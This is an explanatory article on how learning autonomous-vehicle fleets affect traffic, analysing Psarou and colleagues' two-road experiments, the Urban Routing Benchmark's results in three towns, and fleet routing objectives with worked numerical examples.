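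Problems began with about three to five learning CAVs, depending on the algorithm. ISAC and IQL already failed with four. Psarou and colleagues express the threshold as a CAV share of about 15%, but this percentage is a poor guide to what would happen in a city. Four CAVs that meet at the same junction every morning can disrupt each other's learning even if they make up far less than 15% of the city's traffic. A high CAV share might also do little harm if the CAVs' routes rarely cross.

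Averages for CAVs and human drivers can differ because of who is in each group, which is called a composition effect. Starting from the worse pattern, IPPO returned all the vehicles to the long road and brought their average back to 65.9 seconds, the same as before the switch to CAVs. The ten CAVs averaged 69.9 seconds and the twelve human drivers 62.5, which together give the overall average: (10 × 69.9 + 12 × 62.5) ÷ 22 = 65.9. Nobody's trip had changed, because the same choices give the same travel times in this simulator. The ten people who switched to CAVs must already have had longer trips on average, perhaps because of their place in the queue. Comparing each group with the overall average would therefore wrongly suggest that the switch had slowed the CAVs by 4 seconds on average and saved the human drivers more than 3.

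In the better pattern, the same effect hides part of the human drivers' loss. When the CAVs in the follow-up learned almost perfectly, human drivers averaged 51 to 52 seconds and CAVs 57 to 60. The twelve people who kept driving therefore probably needed about 51 seconds before the CAVs arrived, rather than the overall average of 53.1. Under one algorithm, they later averaged 70.3 seconds, so their loss would be about 19 seconds instead of 17.

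### A reward that speeds up learning

The follow-up by Psarou and colleagues also tested whether it would help to base each CAV's reward on both its own travel time and its marginal cost, which is the delay it caused to others. The table shows the average for all 22 vehicles after a few hundred days of training, calculated from the separate averages for CAVs and human drivers. UCB (upper confidence bound) is a simple method that favours routes that look fast or that the CAV has rarely tried. IDQN is a version of IQL that uses a neural network.

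| Algorithm | Own travel time only | Own travel time and delay to all others |
|---|---|---|
| UCB | 65.4 s | 54.2 s |
| MAPPO | 63.3 s | 54.1 s |
| IDQN | 67.5 s | 55.1 s |

With the new reward, the CAVs came close to the best pattern after roughly 100 to 400 episodes. The three-car example suggests why. When A takes the long road, it loses 13 seconds, but B loses 21. If A's reward includes both losses, A has a much stronger incentive to stop taking that road, and the sooner it does, the sooner B can learn from consistent results.

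IDQN's success also shows that a method that normally learns from stored trips can cope with several learners at once. MAPPO's results show that training time matters. With the ordinary reward, it was still at 63.3 seconds after a few hundred days in the follow-up, but it reached 54.0 seconds in the much longer first experiment.

However, this network is an easy test for such a reward, because the road that is best for others is also best for the CAV's own passengers. Psarou and colleagues multiplied the delay to others by 200, so it could far outweigh a CAV's own travel time. That weighting doesn't lengthen the passengers' trips here, but it could in networks where the best road for others is a slower one for them.

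### When human drivers respond

The human drivers in this experiment stayed on their road however long they had to wait, but real drivers would eventually try something else. Psarou and colleagues also ran a version in which human drivers could switch to the other road with a probability of 10%. Traffic that started in the better pattern could then end up in the worse one, with everyone on the long road.

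A likely sequence starts when the CAVs try the long road, which lengthens the wait on the short one. Some human drivers then move to the long road, where they have priority. This makes the short road even slower, so more drivers leave it. In the end, all 22 vehicles are on the long road and need 65.9 seconds on average, almost 13 seconds more than before.

This loss doesn't go away when the training stops, unlike a delay caused by experimenting. No single driver or CAV can save time by returning to the short road. Several would have to return together, and neither human drivers nor independently trained CAVs can arrange that.

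The 10% rule is a crude model of human behaviour. In Ann Arbor, commuters appeared to adjust their expectations slowly, and if that is typical, a few days of odd CAV behaviour would hardly affect them. But if CAVs trained on real roads for years, even drivers who adjust slowly would have time to change their habits. Real drivers may also have a navigation app that shows when the short road is clear again, which could help traffic return to the better pattern.

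### Less regular traffic and larger networks

Although a static network with two roads could be too simple to say much about real cities, Psarou and colleagues argue that real conditions are harder for the algorithms, which already struggle when every trip repeats daily and only two routes exist. Their later work partly supports this. *Optimizing Urban Route Choice for Autonomous Vehicles using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Psarou, 2026), which summarizes this research, describes a version of the small network with random variation in traffic flow and departure times, where the CAVs did not find the best routes even after extensive training.

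They also failed to do so on the street network of Ingolstadt, where travel times varied during training. Psarou takes this variation as a sign that the CAVs had destabilised traffic. A longer average travel time would be stronger evidence, because travel times vary whenever CAVs are trying out routes, even if they are about to find good ones. The revised version of the original paper, *Position* by Psarou, Akman and colleagues (2026), likewise concludes that learning often fails or takes very long in both simple and complex networks. *Urban Routing Benchmark for RL-equipped Connected Autonomous Vehicles* by Akman, Psarou and colleagues reports that many of the same algorithms hardly beat a random choice of routes on real street maps.

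A larger network may be easier in some respects, though. The two-road network is unusual because a single junction links everyone's travel times and traffic is slowest when drivers split between the routes. On many pairs of parallel roads, traffic flows best when drivers spread out, so CAVs that chose routes at random would do less damage there.

### Training in a simulator or on the street

Although 8,000 bad days in a simulator harm nobody, even the 1,000 episodes that the easier case required would mean four years of disruption on real streets.

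Psarou and colleagues doubt that simulators can fully replace tests on real streets. Simulated traffic flows more regularly than real traffic and usually has no accidents. Simulated commuters leave home at the same time every day, while real ones change their plans or stay at home. A real street network can offer as many as 10⁴⁰ feasible routes between two points, whereas the CAVs in these experiments choose from a short list. According to the paper, the most serious gap is the lack of an accurate model of how people choose routes and would respond to CAVs.

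Computing time is another obstacle. Akman and colleagues note that simulating a real-size city once can take hours, while MARL often needs millions of episodes. A million one-hour runs would take one computer 114 years. Parallel simulation helps only up to a point, because the CAVs must learn from one batch of simulated days before they can try something better in the next.

Still, an operator probably wouldn't train CAVs from scratch on public roads. Passengers would not pay for years of random routes, and the company would notice the longer trips long before the 1,000th day. It would more likely train a policy in a simulator or on records of past trips, then put the finished policy on the road. Researchers already do this for driving. Vinitsky (2022), in *From sim-to-real*, developed controllers for autonomous vehicles in simulation and then deployed them. Routing is harder to simulate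 because it depends on the choices of people all over the city, while a driving controller mainly has to react to the vehicles around it.

The operator might use a conventional navigation program instead of MARL. Such a program can calculate the fastest route from current traffic data without random trials. Psarou and colleagues state in the revised version that their results assume CAVs that learn their routes by MARL. The experiments therefore show what could happen under that assumption, and they are not evidence that Waymo's cars or any other existing fleet slow traffic in this way.

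The researchers argue that even if CAVs were trained in simulation, they would still need to do some learning on the street. If simulated people respond differently from real ones, a policy that worked in the simulator may choose poor routes in the city and need correction there. The 22-vehicle experiment can't show how large this problem would be, because a simulator of that network would correctly send everyone down the short road, and the CAVs could take it from the first day without disturbing anybody. Testing the argument would require training CAVs with one model of human behaviour and then running them among simulated drivers who follow another.

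Another option is to have one central program choose the routes of all CAVs, since it could account for its own vehicles' trials. Psarou and colleagues agree that centralisation can speed up learning in some cases, but object that it requires travellers to reveal their destinations. It also becomes difficult as the fleet grows, since ten CAVs with two roads have 1,024 combinations of routes and twenty have more than a million. The paper reports an average of 39.5 seconds for a centralised version, but this result doesn't help in judging the benefit. It is below the 53.1 seconds that the paper calls the optimum, so the two figures can't describe the same traffic.

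A central program would also cover only one company's vehicles. Suppose two companies update their routing every night from the day's travel times. On Monday, the northern road is slow and the southern road is clear, so both companies send more cars south on Tuesday. Either shift alone would have balanced the traffic, but together they congest the southern road, and on Wednesday both companies send their cars back north. This happens even though neither company experiments with random routes, because each learns from conditions that the other's next update will change.

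## What did the Urban Routing Benchmark find on real street maps?

CAVs that are still learning might disturb each other less on a real street map than in the 22-vehicle network, where they all met at one junction. Akman and colleagues tested this in *URB*. In all three towns they simulated, overall traffic was slower after the CAVs had learned their routes than before. It is much harder to tell from the published averages whether the people who kept driving lost time.

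### Three towns and 6,000 days of training

*URB* offers 29 street networks with matching data on trips, and the main results cover three of them.

| Town | Drivers | Drivers who switch to CAVs | Road sections on the map | Average trip before CAVs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| St. Arnoult | 222 | about 90 | 2,011 | 3.15 min |
| Provins | 523 | about 210 | 4,216 | 2.80 min |
| Ingolstadt | 1,035 | about 415 | 1,426 | 4.21 min |

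Ingolstadt has the most vehicles and the smallest map, with about six times as many vehicles per road section as the French towns. If CAVs delay other vehicles anywhere in this experiment, they should do so there.

Each simulated day covers half an hour of traffic, and each driver has four routes to choose from. As Akman and colleagues describe on their conference slides, human drivers first spend 200 days settling into habits. Then 40% of them switch to CAVs, which train for 6,000 days while the remaining drivers keep their habits. The results come from a final 100 days, when the CAVs follow what they have learned.

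The CAVs use four of the algorithms from the 22-vehicle experiment: IPPO, IQL, MAPPO and QMIX. The benchmark compares these with simple methods. One picks a random route every day, another always takes the route that would be quickest on empty roads, and a third, called "greedy", chooses routes centrally, using one shared set of data instead of a separate model for each CAV.

### How fast were the CAVs?

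COeXISTENCE, the Kraków research project that built the benchmark, publishes revised results on its software page, *Urban Routing Benchmark*. The table gives the CAVs' average travel times in minutes. The learning algorithms' figures are averages over five runs.

| How the CAVs choose routes | St. Arnoult | Provins | Ingolstadt |
|---|---|---|---|
| (All drivers before CAVs) | 3.15 | 2.80 | 4.21 |
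| IPPO | 3.33 | 2.98 | 4.71 |
| IQL | 3.53 | 3.01 | 4.81 |
| MAPPO | 3.51 | 3.05 | 4.82 |
| QMIX | 3.21 | 3.14 | 4.87 |
| Random route | 3.58 | 3.04 | 4.81 |
| Quickest route on empty roads | 3.01 | 2.76 | 4.37 |
| Greedy | 3.01 | 2.74 | 4.24 |

In every town, CAVs using the four learning algorithms were slower on average than human drivers had been before the CAVs were deployed. IQL and MAPPO did little or no better than random choice, even though MAPPO had found the right road in the 22-vehicle network. Only IPPO beat random choice in all three towns, and its advantage in Provins was less than four seconds.

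Average travel time for all vehicles also rose under every learning algorithm. The increase ranged from 3% for QMIX in St. Arnoult to 7% for QMIX in Ingolstadt, or about 5 to 17 seconds per trip. This is the benchmark's most reliable result because the averages before and after cover the same people.

### The best run and the average run

QMIX looked much better in the first version of Akman and colleagues' paper, from May 2025, which reported the best of three runs for each algorithm. In Ingolstadt, QMIX was the best of the learning algorithms, with travel times of 4.55 minutes for CAVs and 4.36 for all vehicles. In St. Arnoult, it brought the CAVs' travel time down to 3.12 minutes, just below the baseline of 3.15, and beat the baseline in two of three runs.

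QMIX has the worst five-run average of the four algorithms in Ingolstadt. Its results varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.33 minutes. If they follow a bell curve around 4.87 minutes, the best of three runs would typically be about 4.6. Picking the best run could therefore account for most of the difference between the two versions.

In St. Arnoult, the revised results give QMIX a win rate of 80%, so its CAVs were faster than human drivers in four of five runs, but their average travel time of 3.21 minutes is above the baseline. One bad run would explain this. Four runs at 3.12 minutes and one at 3.58 would produce exactly the published mean and standard deviation, and 3.58 minutes is also the average for CAVs that choose routes at random. QMIX probably found fairly good routes in four runs and learned nothing useful in the other.

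An average over five runs is a better guide to an algorithm's expected performance than the best run. But an operator could train several policies in a simulator and deploy only the best one, so the best run is also informative if the operator retests that policy on days not used to select it.

### Simple rules beat the learners

In all three towns, CAVs that took the route that would be quickest on empty roads had shorter travel times than CAVs trained with any learning algorithm. In Ingolstadt, they were 20 seconds faster than those trained with IPPO, the best learning algorithm there. The greedy method matched this result in St. Arnoult and beat it in the other two towns. It kept the average travel time for all vehicles within 0.01 minutes of the baseline in every town.

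Good routes were therefore available, but the learners failed to find them. The slowdown in *URB* comes from poor routing, as in the 22-vehicle network, so it is weak evidence about the effects of a fleet that uses conventional navigation software.

However, neither simple rule made traffic as a whole faster at a 40% CAV share, possibly because the simulated drivers had already found routes that were hard to improve on after 200 days of practice. If so, even a perfect algorithm would have gained little by these measures, and the benchmark is better at detecting bad routing than good routing. Some improvement was possible in Ingolstadt, though, since CAVs did become faster there when Psarou and colleagues later used a different learning algorithm.

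Akman and colleagues also tested a scenario in which all 222 drivers in St. Arnoult switch to CAVs. When every vehicle took its quickest empty-road route, the average travel time was 3.09 minutes, 2% less than before the switch. This rule does not account for congestion, so the shorter time suggests that St. Arnoult has very little. It also means that the human drivers had not found all the quickest routes in 200 days of practice.

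### Detours or congestion?

Under the four learning algorithms, vehicles drove an average of 0.03 to 0.09 km further per trip than before CAVs were introduced, and their average speed fell by 0.2 to 1 km/h, according to COeXISTENCE-PROJECT.

The trips are short, so these changes are proportionally larger than they look. In St. Arnoult, the published figures are consistent with an average trip of about 1.6 km at 31 km/h. With MAPPO, the average distance grew by 0.09 km, which takes about 0.17 minutes at that speed, so detours caused most of the 0.20-minute increase in travel time. In Ingolstadt, the figures are consistent with a trip of about 2 km at 29 km/h. IPPO added 0.06 km, which accounts for about 0.12 minutes of the 0.20-minute increase, and lower speed accounts for the rest.

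The human drivers kept their routing habits, so nearly all the extra distance must come from the CAVs. In St. Arnoult, the CAVs had learned to take roundabout routes. The average increase there was 0.09 km across all vehicles, which means more than 0.2 km for each CAV, or about 14% of a typical trip.

The empty-road rule helps show whether congestion or slower side streets reduced the speed. In Ingolstadt, vehicles drove slightly shorter distances under this rule than before, yet their average speed fell by 0.45 km/h and the average trip took 0.08 minutes longer. Each CAV was on the route that would have been quickest without other traffic, so the extra time must come from other vehicles, in queues or at junctions, and not from slower streets. Many CAVs with similar trips probably chose the same road and filled it.

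In St. Arnoult, the same rule caused no such delay and speed hardly changed. Speeds were lower under the learning algorithms, more likely because of side streets than congestion.

### Did human drivers lose time?

Akman and colleagues conclude that connected autonomous vehicles lengthen human drivers' travel times. They reported in the first version of the paper that these times rose in every case, and wrote in the conference slides that "humans are disadvantaged". The evidence for longer human travel times is weaker than the evidence that traffic as a whole became slower.

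The human average follows from the other two averages even where a table leaves it out. With a CAV share of 40%:

0.4 × t_CAV + 0.6 × t_HDV = t_test

For QMIX in Ingolstadt in the first version, this gives t_HDV = (4.36 − 0.4 × 4.55) ÷ 0.6 = 4.23 minutes, against a baseline of 4.21. The revised results by COeXISTENCE-PROJECT include the human averages directly, and all of them satisfy the formula, apart from rounding. They are in minutes:

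| How the CAVs choose routes | St. Arnoult | Provins | Ingolstadt |
|---|---|---|---|
| (All drivers before CAVs) | 3.15 | 2.80 | 4.21 |
| IPPO | 3.25 | 2.85 | 4.21 |
| IQL | 3.24 | 2.85 | 4.23 |
| MAPPO | 3.25 | 2.84 | 4.21 |
| QMIX | 3.25 | 2.85 | 4.24 |
| Random route | 3.25 | 2.85 | 4.22 |
| Quickest route on empty roads | 3.25 | 2.84 | 4.23 |
| Greedy | 3.24 | 2.84 | 4.20 |

In St. Arnoult, human drivers appear to lose about 0.1 minutes, or 6 seconds, whichever routes the CAVs take. CAVs take 3.58 minutes on random routes and 3.01 on the quickest routes, but human drivers average 3.25 in both cases. This suggests that the CAVs' routes aren't causing the delay, because better or worse routes should then change it. Provins has the same pattern, with an apparent loss of 0.04 to 0.05 minutes.

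This pattern could be a composition effect, because the baseline of 3.15 minutes is an average over all 222 drivers, while the later average covers only the 60% who still drive. This would explain the whole gap if the people who switched had averaged 3.00 minutes when they drove themselves.

Chance alone could produce a difference of that size between two randomly chosen groups. If individual travel times have a standard deviation of 1.5 minutes, randomly splitting 222 drivers into groups of 89 and 133 typically produces a gap of about 0.2 minutes. Repeating the experiment would not remove the gap if the same drivers switch to autonomous vehicles each time. That seems to be the case in *URB*, because the baseline is identical in all runs and the human average in St. Arnoult varies by less than half a second between runs of the same algorithm.

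The scenario with only CAVs gives a rough estimate of how much of the 0.1 minutes comes from composition. Under the empty-road rule, all 222 vehicles average 3.09 minutes, and the 40% who switch in the mixed scenario average 3.01. Traffic in St. Arnoult is so light that this 40% would probably need about the same time in both scenarios. The other 60% must then average (3.09 − 0.4 × 3.01) ÷ 0.6 = 3.14 minutes under the same rule. So the people who keep driving in the mixed scenario seem to have longer trips than those who switch, by about 0.13 minutes.

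Before CAVs arrived, the average travel time for everyone was 0.06 minutes above the empty-road figure. If the same difference applied to both groups, the people who kept driving averaged 3.20 minutes at that time. Their later average of 3.25 minutes would then include a real loss of about 0.05 minutes, or 3 seconds, and the other half of the gap would come from which people kept driving. This estimate is fragile because it combines two versions of the results, and a rounding error of 0.01 minutes is a fifth of the estimated loss.

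Even if the 3-second loss is real, the CAVs' routes might not be the cause, since the loss would be the same for good routes and random ones. A more likely cause is something all the runs share, perhaps that the human drivers stop learning on day 200. Continuing the simulation with the drivers' habits fixed and no CAVs would test this. The published results include a row for human-only traffic, but its values equal the baseline in all three towns and may simply be copied from it.

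The composition effect also changes the meaning of QMIX's wins in St. Arnoult. In a run where CAVs average 3.12 minutes and human drivers 3.25, all vehicles average 3.20, up from 3.15 before deployment. The CAVs count as winners because they are faster than the average driver. But the people inside them probably needed only 3.00 to 3.07 minutes when they drove themselves, so their trips became longer.

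### Ingolstadt is different

In Ingolstadt, human drivers' average travel time does differ with the CAVs' routing method. It is 4.20 minutes under the greedy method and 4.24 under QMIX, a difference of about 2.4 seconds, or 1% of the trip. If the same people drive in both cases, the difference cannot come from a change in who is included in the average. It suggests that human drivers are slightly worse off when CAVs choose routes badly. This fits the heavier traffic in Ingolstadt, where vehicles get in each other's way more often.

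Human drivers' average travel time under IPPO and MAPPO equals the pre-deployment baseline of 4.21 minutes, and under the greedy method it is slightly lower. Taken at face value, these figures contradict the statement that human times rose in every case.

But the composition of the group can also hide a loss. If the people who kept driving had slightly shorter trips than average, say 4.15 minutes, they would have lost between 3 and 5 seconds each. Psarou and colleagues found a 1.66% loss in Ingolstadt with another algorithm, which is about 4 seconds on a trip of 4.21 minutes. A modest difference between the groups could hide a loss that small in *URB*.

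### A training cost that does not add up

The training cost c could in principle answer the question, because it compares each driver with their own past. Its values are also far larger than the differences after training. In Ingolstadt, COeXISTENCE-PROJECT reports a training cost for human drivers of 1.3 to 2.2 minutes a day under the learning algorithms, on trips that normally take about four minutes. If this is right, human drivers lost much more time while the CAVs were learning than afterwards.

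However, the published values of c don't match its definition. CAVs that always take the quickest empty-road route learn nothing, so their training days should resemble their testing days. In St. Arnoult, all vehicles together average 3.15 minutes under this rule, the same as the baseline, so c should be about zero, but the published figure is 0.55 minutes. Random choice doesn't involve learning either, and its c should be 3.38 − 3.15 = 0.23 minutes, but the published figure is 0.60.

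The scenario with only CAVs has the same problem, even though composition plays no role there. Under the empty-road rule, the average trip took 0.06 minutes less than before, but Akman and colleagues report a positive training cost of 0.17 minutes.

One entry for Ingolstadt is inconsistent with the rest of its row. Under the empty-road rule, c is 0.24 minutes for CAVs and 0.55 for human drivers. The weighted average is 0.4 × 0.24 + 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.43 minutes, but the row gives 0.87 for all vehicles. A CAV value of about 1.35 would fit, so the 0.24 may be a typing error.

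The formula on the software page doesn't explain the published values, since it adds up the differences over all training days. For random choice in St. Arnoult, 6,000 days at 0.23 minutes would come to 1,380 minutes, so the published values can't be sums. They might be averages that count time saved as if it were time lost. That would explain positive values for rules that changed little on average. It would not easily explain why the empty-road rule's value is 1.21 minutes per CAV when 40% of vehicles follow it and only 0.17 when all of them do, although the two figures come from different versions of the results.

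Comparisons between rows may still be useful if the same error affects all of them. In Ingolstadt, the training cost for human drivers is 0.49 minutes when CAVs choose at random and at least 1.27 minutes when they learn. Learning CAVs could plausibly do more harm because they may all try the same road on the same day, while random choices spread them out. In St. Arnoult, the two figures are 0.09 and about 0.14 minutes, so there is little sign that learning does extra harm there.

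It is therefore unclear how much time human drivers lost during training, and whether those in St. Arnoult and Provins lost any afterwards. The benchmark records individual trips on each simulated day. Comparing the travel times of people who never switched to autonomous vehicles with their own times in the last 50 days before deployment would answer both questions without new simulations.

### How far do the results carry?

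CAVs and human drivers drive identically in the benchmark, so it leaves out any travel time that CAVs might save or add by keeping different gaps or braking more gently. Demand is also fixed, so faster trips can't attract more traffic.

The simulation covers half an hour of traffic, which is enough to fill some junctions but shorter than a real rush hour. If CAVs cause a queue at the end of that period, the simulation misses the delay to drivers who would have left ten minutes later. The trips are also very short. A 200-metre detour is a large part of a 1.6 km journey but would hardly matter on a 15 km commute, although a longer commute offers more opportunities to choose a bad route.

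All CAVs belong to a single fleet, so the results don't cover competing companies. The human drivers never change their habits in response to the CAVs, although such changes could reduce the time they lose or spread the congestion.

In St. Arnoult, Akman and colleagues varied two of the assumptions, the amount of traffic and the information available to the CAVs. They conclude that these algorithms still face open problems with large numbers of vehicles, restricted information and credit assignment, which means working out which vehicle's choice caused a result that many vehicles share. They did not repeat this analysis in Ingolstadt, the town where congestion matters most.

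The three towns are also a small sample. Most of the other available maps cover small areas of the region around Paris, with trips taken from a simulated population, according to COeXISTENCE-PROJECT's *OpenURB*. A large city with long queues at several bottlenecks could give different results, because CAVs there could both avoid more congestion and cause more of it.

*OpenURB*, a later offshoot of the benchmark, drops the assumption that 40% of drivers switch on a single day and never switch back. The number of CAVs can change during the simulation, either on a fixed schedule or in response to how CAV and human drivers' travel times compare. It also measures how much each change disrupts traffic and how well traffic recovers. When the number of CAVs depends on travel times, a routing method that makes them slow could lose passengers before it has finished learning, while faster CAVs could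 raise their share well above 40%.

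## Can vehicles that choose good routes still cost human drivers time?

In the Urban Routing Benchmark, traffic slowed because the CAVs chose bad routes. But human drivers can also lose time when every CAV takes the quickest road available, or when a fleet operator finds the best combination of routes for all its vehicles. A hypothetical example with two roads shows how.

### Two roads and three objectives

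Suppose 1,000 people drive from a suburb to the town centre every morning. Road A is short but fills up quickly, and the trip takes 10 + n/50 minutes when n cars use it. Road B is longer but has more room, and the trip takes 18 + n/200 minutes. At first, 400 people use road A and take 18 minutes, while 600 use road B and take 21. The average trip takes 19.8 minutes.

Then 400 of these drivers switch to CAVs, 160 from road A and 240 from road B. The other 600 keep driving on their usual roads. Both groups averaged 19.8 minutes before the switch, so there is no composition effect. The routing software has exact travel times and makes no mistakes. The results, in minutes, depend on what it minimises:

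| What the CAVs minimise | CAVs on road A | Road A | Road B | CAV average | Human average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Before the switch) | – | 18.0 | 21.0 | 19.8 | 19.8 |
| Each CAV its own time | 280 | 20.4 | 20.4 | 20.4 | 20.4 |
| The fleet's total time | 180 | 18.4 | 20.9 | 19.775 | 19.9 |
| Everyone's total time | 120 | 17.2 | 21.2 | 20.0 | 19.6 |

When each CAV minimises only its own time, CAVs move to road A because it is faster. The first one to move saves its passenger 3 minutes. It also delays the 400 cars on road A by a total of 8 minutes and saves the cars still on road B a total of about 3 minutes, so total travel time rises by 2 minutes. More CAVs follow until both roads take 20.4 minutes, which is the user equilibrium. Both groups are now 0.6 minutes slower on average, but only people who were already using road A lose time. Human drivers there take 2.4 minutes longer than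 before, while those on road B save 0.6 minutes.

If one operator routes all 400 CAVs to minimise their total travel time, it sends only 180 of them to road A. Each CAV saves 1.5 seconds on average, and each human driver loses 6 seconds. These amounts are small, but each day they add up to 10 minutes saved by the fleet and 60 minutes lost by human drivers.

A fleet that minimises everyone's total travel time puts 280 CAVs on the slow road, more than the 240 whose passengers used it before. This lengthens its passengers' trips by an average of 0.2 minutes and shortens human drivers' trips by the same amount.

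### Why a fleet differs from separate selfish drivers

A selfish driver compares only the travel times of the two roads. A fleet operator also has to consider that each of its cars slows down its other cars. Toso, Parise and colleagues (2024), in *On the impact of coordinated fleets size on traffic efficiency*, express this as a marginal delay for each road:

marginal delay = travel time + (number of fleet vehicles on the road × slope of the travel-time curve)

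In the example, separate selfish CAVs stop switching roads when 280 of them are on road A. If an operator then took control and moved one of them to road B, that car's own travel time would hardly change, but the other CAVs on road A would save a total of about 5.6 minutes and those on road B would lose 0.6. The operator therefore keeps moving cars until the marginal delays on the two roads are equal, which happens with 180 CAVs on road A (18.4 + 180/50 = 22 minutes) and 220 on road B (20.9 + 220/200 = 22 minutes).

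The formula leaves out delays to human drivers. Another CAV adds 4.8 minutes to their combined travel time on road A but only 1.8 on road B. Because the operator ignores this difference, it puts more cars on road A than would be best for everyone.

A larger fleet takes more of the congestion into account when routing its cars. A fleet of one car behaves like a selfish driver, while a fleet containing every car in the city would aim for the system optimum. Competition between fleets therefore brings the result closer to selfish routing. If two companies each routed 200 of the 400 CAVs to minimise their own fleet's total travel time, together they would send about 213 to road A. CAVs would then average 19.84 minutes and human drivers 20.07, so both groups would be slower than before the switch.

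A single fleet's routing also creates a conflict among its own passengers. It sends 220 of them along road B, which takes 20.9 minutes, although any one of them could drive themselves along road A in about 18.4. The operator could let passengers take turns on road A, but someone who drove that way every day would still have a shorter trip on average.

### What changes if human drivers react?

Human drivers lose time in this example partly because of how traffic was split between the two roads before the switch. Only 400 cars used road A, compared with 520 in user equilibrium, so road A was quicker than the other road. Selfish CAVs therefore moved onto road A, which congests faster. The initial split also happened to be close to the system optimum of 360 cars on road A, so there was little to improve.

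The result is different if too many people use road A to begin with. Suppose 600 drivers take road A and need 22 minutes, 400 take road B and need 20, and 40% of the drivers on each road switch to CAVs. Selfish CAVs would move from road A to road B until both took 20.4 minutes, which would save CAV users and human drivers 0.8 minutes each on average. A fleet that minimised its own total travel time would cut its average from 21.2 to 20.3 minutes, and the human drivers' average would fall to 20.0.

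The example also assumes that the remaining drivers never change roads. If they always moved to the faster one, both roads would take 20.4 minutes under all three objectives. If a fleet kept its cars off road A to relieve it, human drivers would switch to it and fill the space. Their trips would take longer than at the start, but the CAVs wouldn't be the cause. Travel times would have reached 20.4 minutes without CAVs if these drivers had always taken the faster road.

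A fleet changes this result only when it is too large for human drivers to offset. In the example, a fleet that minimises its own total travel time has no effect until it makes up 60% of the cars. At that point, all human drivers are on road A, so none are left on road B to switch. At 80%, the fleet would average 20.2 minutes and human drivers 18.8, so both would save time compared with 20.4 minutes.

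Toso and colleagues prove that this pattern holds in general for parallel roads between one starting point and one destination. As the fleet's share grows, total travel time and human drivers' travel time both stay the same or fall. In their three-road example, the fleet has no effect until its share reaches about 25%. The proof covers delays that grow with up to the third power of traffic, so it excludes the exponent of 4 that many traffic models use.

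On other street layouts, even drivers who react perfectly can be worse off. Toso and colleagues cite 2023 work by Battifarano and Qian in which fleets made traffic less efficient when drivers had several starting points and destinations. Yi and Wei found that even CAVs routed to minimise everyone's total travel time can increase it. In their example, five routes share some of their roads, and total travel time rises as the CAV share grows from zero to about 5%. The CAVs move to a slow direct road to relieve the other roads, but they lose more time than human drivers save.

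### When extra traffic makes a road faster

The proofs for parallel roads also assume that a road gets slower as it fills. Adaptive traffic lights can reverse this, because they give more green time to a busy approach. Psarou, Descormier and Kucharski (2025), in *Equilibria in Routing Games With Connected Autonomous Vehicles May Not Be Strong*, simulated ten CAVs and five human drivers choosing between a short and a long route. At first, all 15 took the short one, and nobody could save time by switching alone.

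The long route has 19 seconds of green in each 50-second cycle. If at least two vehicles use it, the light adapts overnight to give it 31 seconds, and the short route's green time drops from 21 seconds to 9. Three CAVs that switch to the long route together can therefore all shorten their trips, from 58, 59 and 59 seconds to 52, 52 and 57. However, another CAV's trip lengthens from 27 seconds to 77, and the average for all ten CAVs rises from 48 seconds to 57.

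Psarou and colleagues call such a group a club. They report that average travel times rose by about 30%, with a slightly larger increase for human drivers than for CAVs. This is inconsistent with the 17% increase in the CAV averages, so it's unclear how much time human drivers lost. When others could react, a fourth CAV and one human driver also moved to the long route. After that, nobody could gain by switching alone, and the three founders were still 1 to 7 seconds faster than at the start.

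Such clubs appeared in 244 of the combinations of traffic and signal settings that the researchers tried. They prove that no club can form on this network when the signals are fixed, because the club's last car would be at least as fast taking the long route alone. Forming a club also requires someone to calculate who would gain from each possible combination of routes. The experiment shows that the effect can exist, but not how common it would be in a city.

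### Human drivers with habits and preferences

Most real drivers probably fall between those who never change roads and those who always find the fastest one. Jamróz and colleagues simulated such drivers in their two-route model, where the short route quickly becomes congested.

The human drivers' fixed preferences between the two routes have a standard deviation of about 6.4 minutes, so many stay on the route they like even when it takes several minutes longer. On 10% of days, a driver picks a route at random instead.

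The fleet operator has a large advantage. Every morning, it can predict exactly how many human drivers will take each route. It then divides its CAVs between the two routes so as to minimise

(CAV weight × total CAV time) + (human weight × total human time)

Jamróz and colleagues tested five sets of weights, with CAV shares from zero to 100%. Their "selfish" fleet minimises its vehicles' total travel time, which is not the same as each vehicle minimising its own.

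| Fleet | CAV weight | Human weight | Small CAV shares | Large CAV shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 1 | 0 | CAVs gain, humans lose | Both gain, humans more |
| Social | 1 | 1 | CAVs lose, humans gain | Both gain if the share is very large |
| Altruistic | 0 | 1 | CAVs lose, humans gain | CAVs lose much more, humans gain |
| Malicious | 0 | −1 | CAVs gain, humans lose | Travel times swing, both can lose |
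| Disruptive | 1 | −9 | CAVs gain, humans lose | Travel times swing, both can lose |

With the selfish fleet, human drivers lose time when the CAV share is below about 25% and gain time when it is higher. A small fleet sends all its cars down the short route. By a rough calculation with the model's formulas, about 664 of the 1,000 drivers use the short route before the switch, and it takes them 13.8 minutes, compared with 17.6 on the long route. That is fewer than the 755 in user equilibrium, because some people prefer the long route.

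If 100 drivers become CAVs and all take the short route, that route gains about 34 cars. Human drivers notice the delay, and about 20 of them move away, which leaves 13 or 14 extra cars. The average human trip then takes 15 seconds longer, about 15.35 minutes instead of 15.1. CAV trips take 14.2 minutes, so their passengers save almost a minute. Human drivers' reactions undo more than half of the increase in cars on the short route, but not all of it, because most people with a strong preference stay where they are.

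As the fleet grows, its cars increasingly delay one another on the short route, so the operator sends some of them on the long route. When every vehicle is a CAV, only about 60% take the short route, which is the system optimum. At large CAV shares, human drivers gain more than CAVs because a larger proportion of human drivers stay on the short route, where the fleet has reduced congestion.

The spread of human drivers' route preferences determines how much the fleet can gain at their expense. Jamróz and colleagues varied this spread from almost nothing to so much that choices looked random. When people had weak preferences and nearly always took the faster route, both groups gained, human drivers the most, especially at large CAV shares. When choices were close to random, the short route had a lot of spare capacity, CAVs gained the most, and human drivers tended to lose slightly.

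This explains why human drivers can lose time here even though Toso and colleagues prove that they can't on parallel roads. The proof assumes that every human driver takes the fastest route. GPS records from Minneapolis–St. Paul show that most people did not take the shortest path, which suggests that real cities are closer to the model with preferences in this respect. However, the size of the preferences is an assumption, and a spread of more than six minutes is large for a 15-minute trip.

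The amount of traffic also matters. With 250 vehicles instead of 1,000, the short route takes about 6 minutes and the long one 15, so the operator sends every CAV the short way even when CAVs make up a large share of traffic. Each additional CAV makes that route a little slower, and human drivers lose more time as the CAV share grows. In very heavy traffic, switching to a CAV makes little difference.

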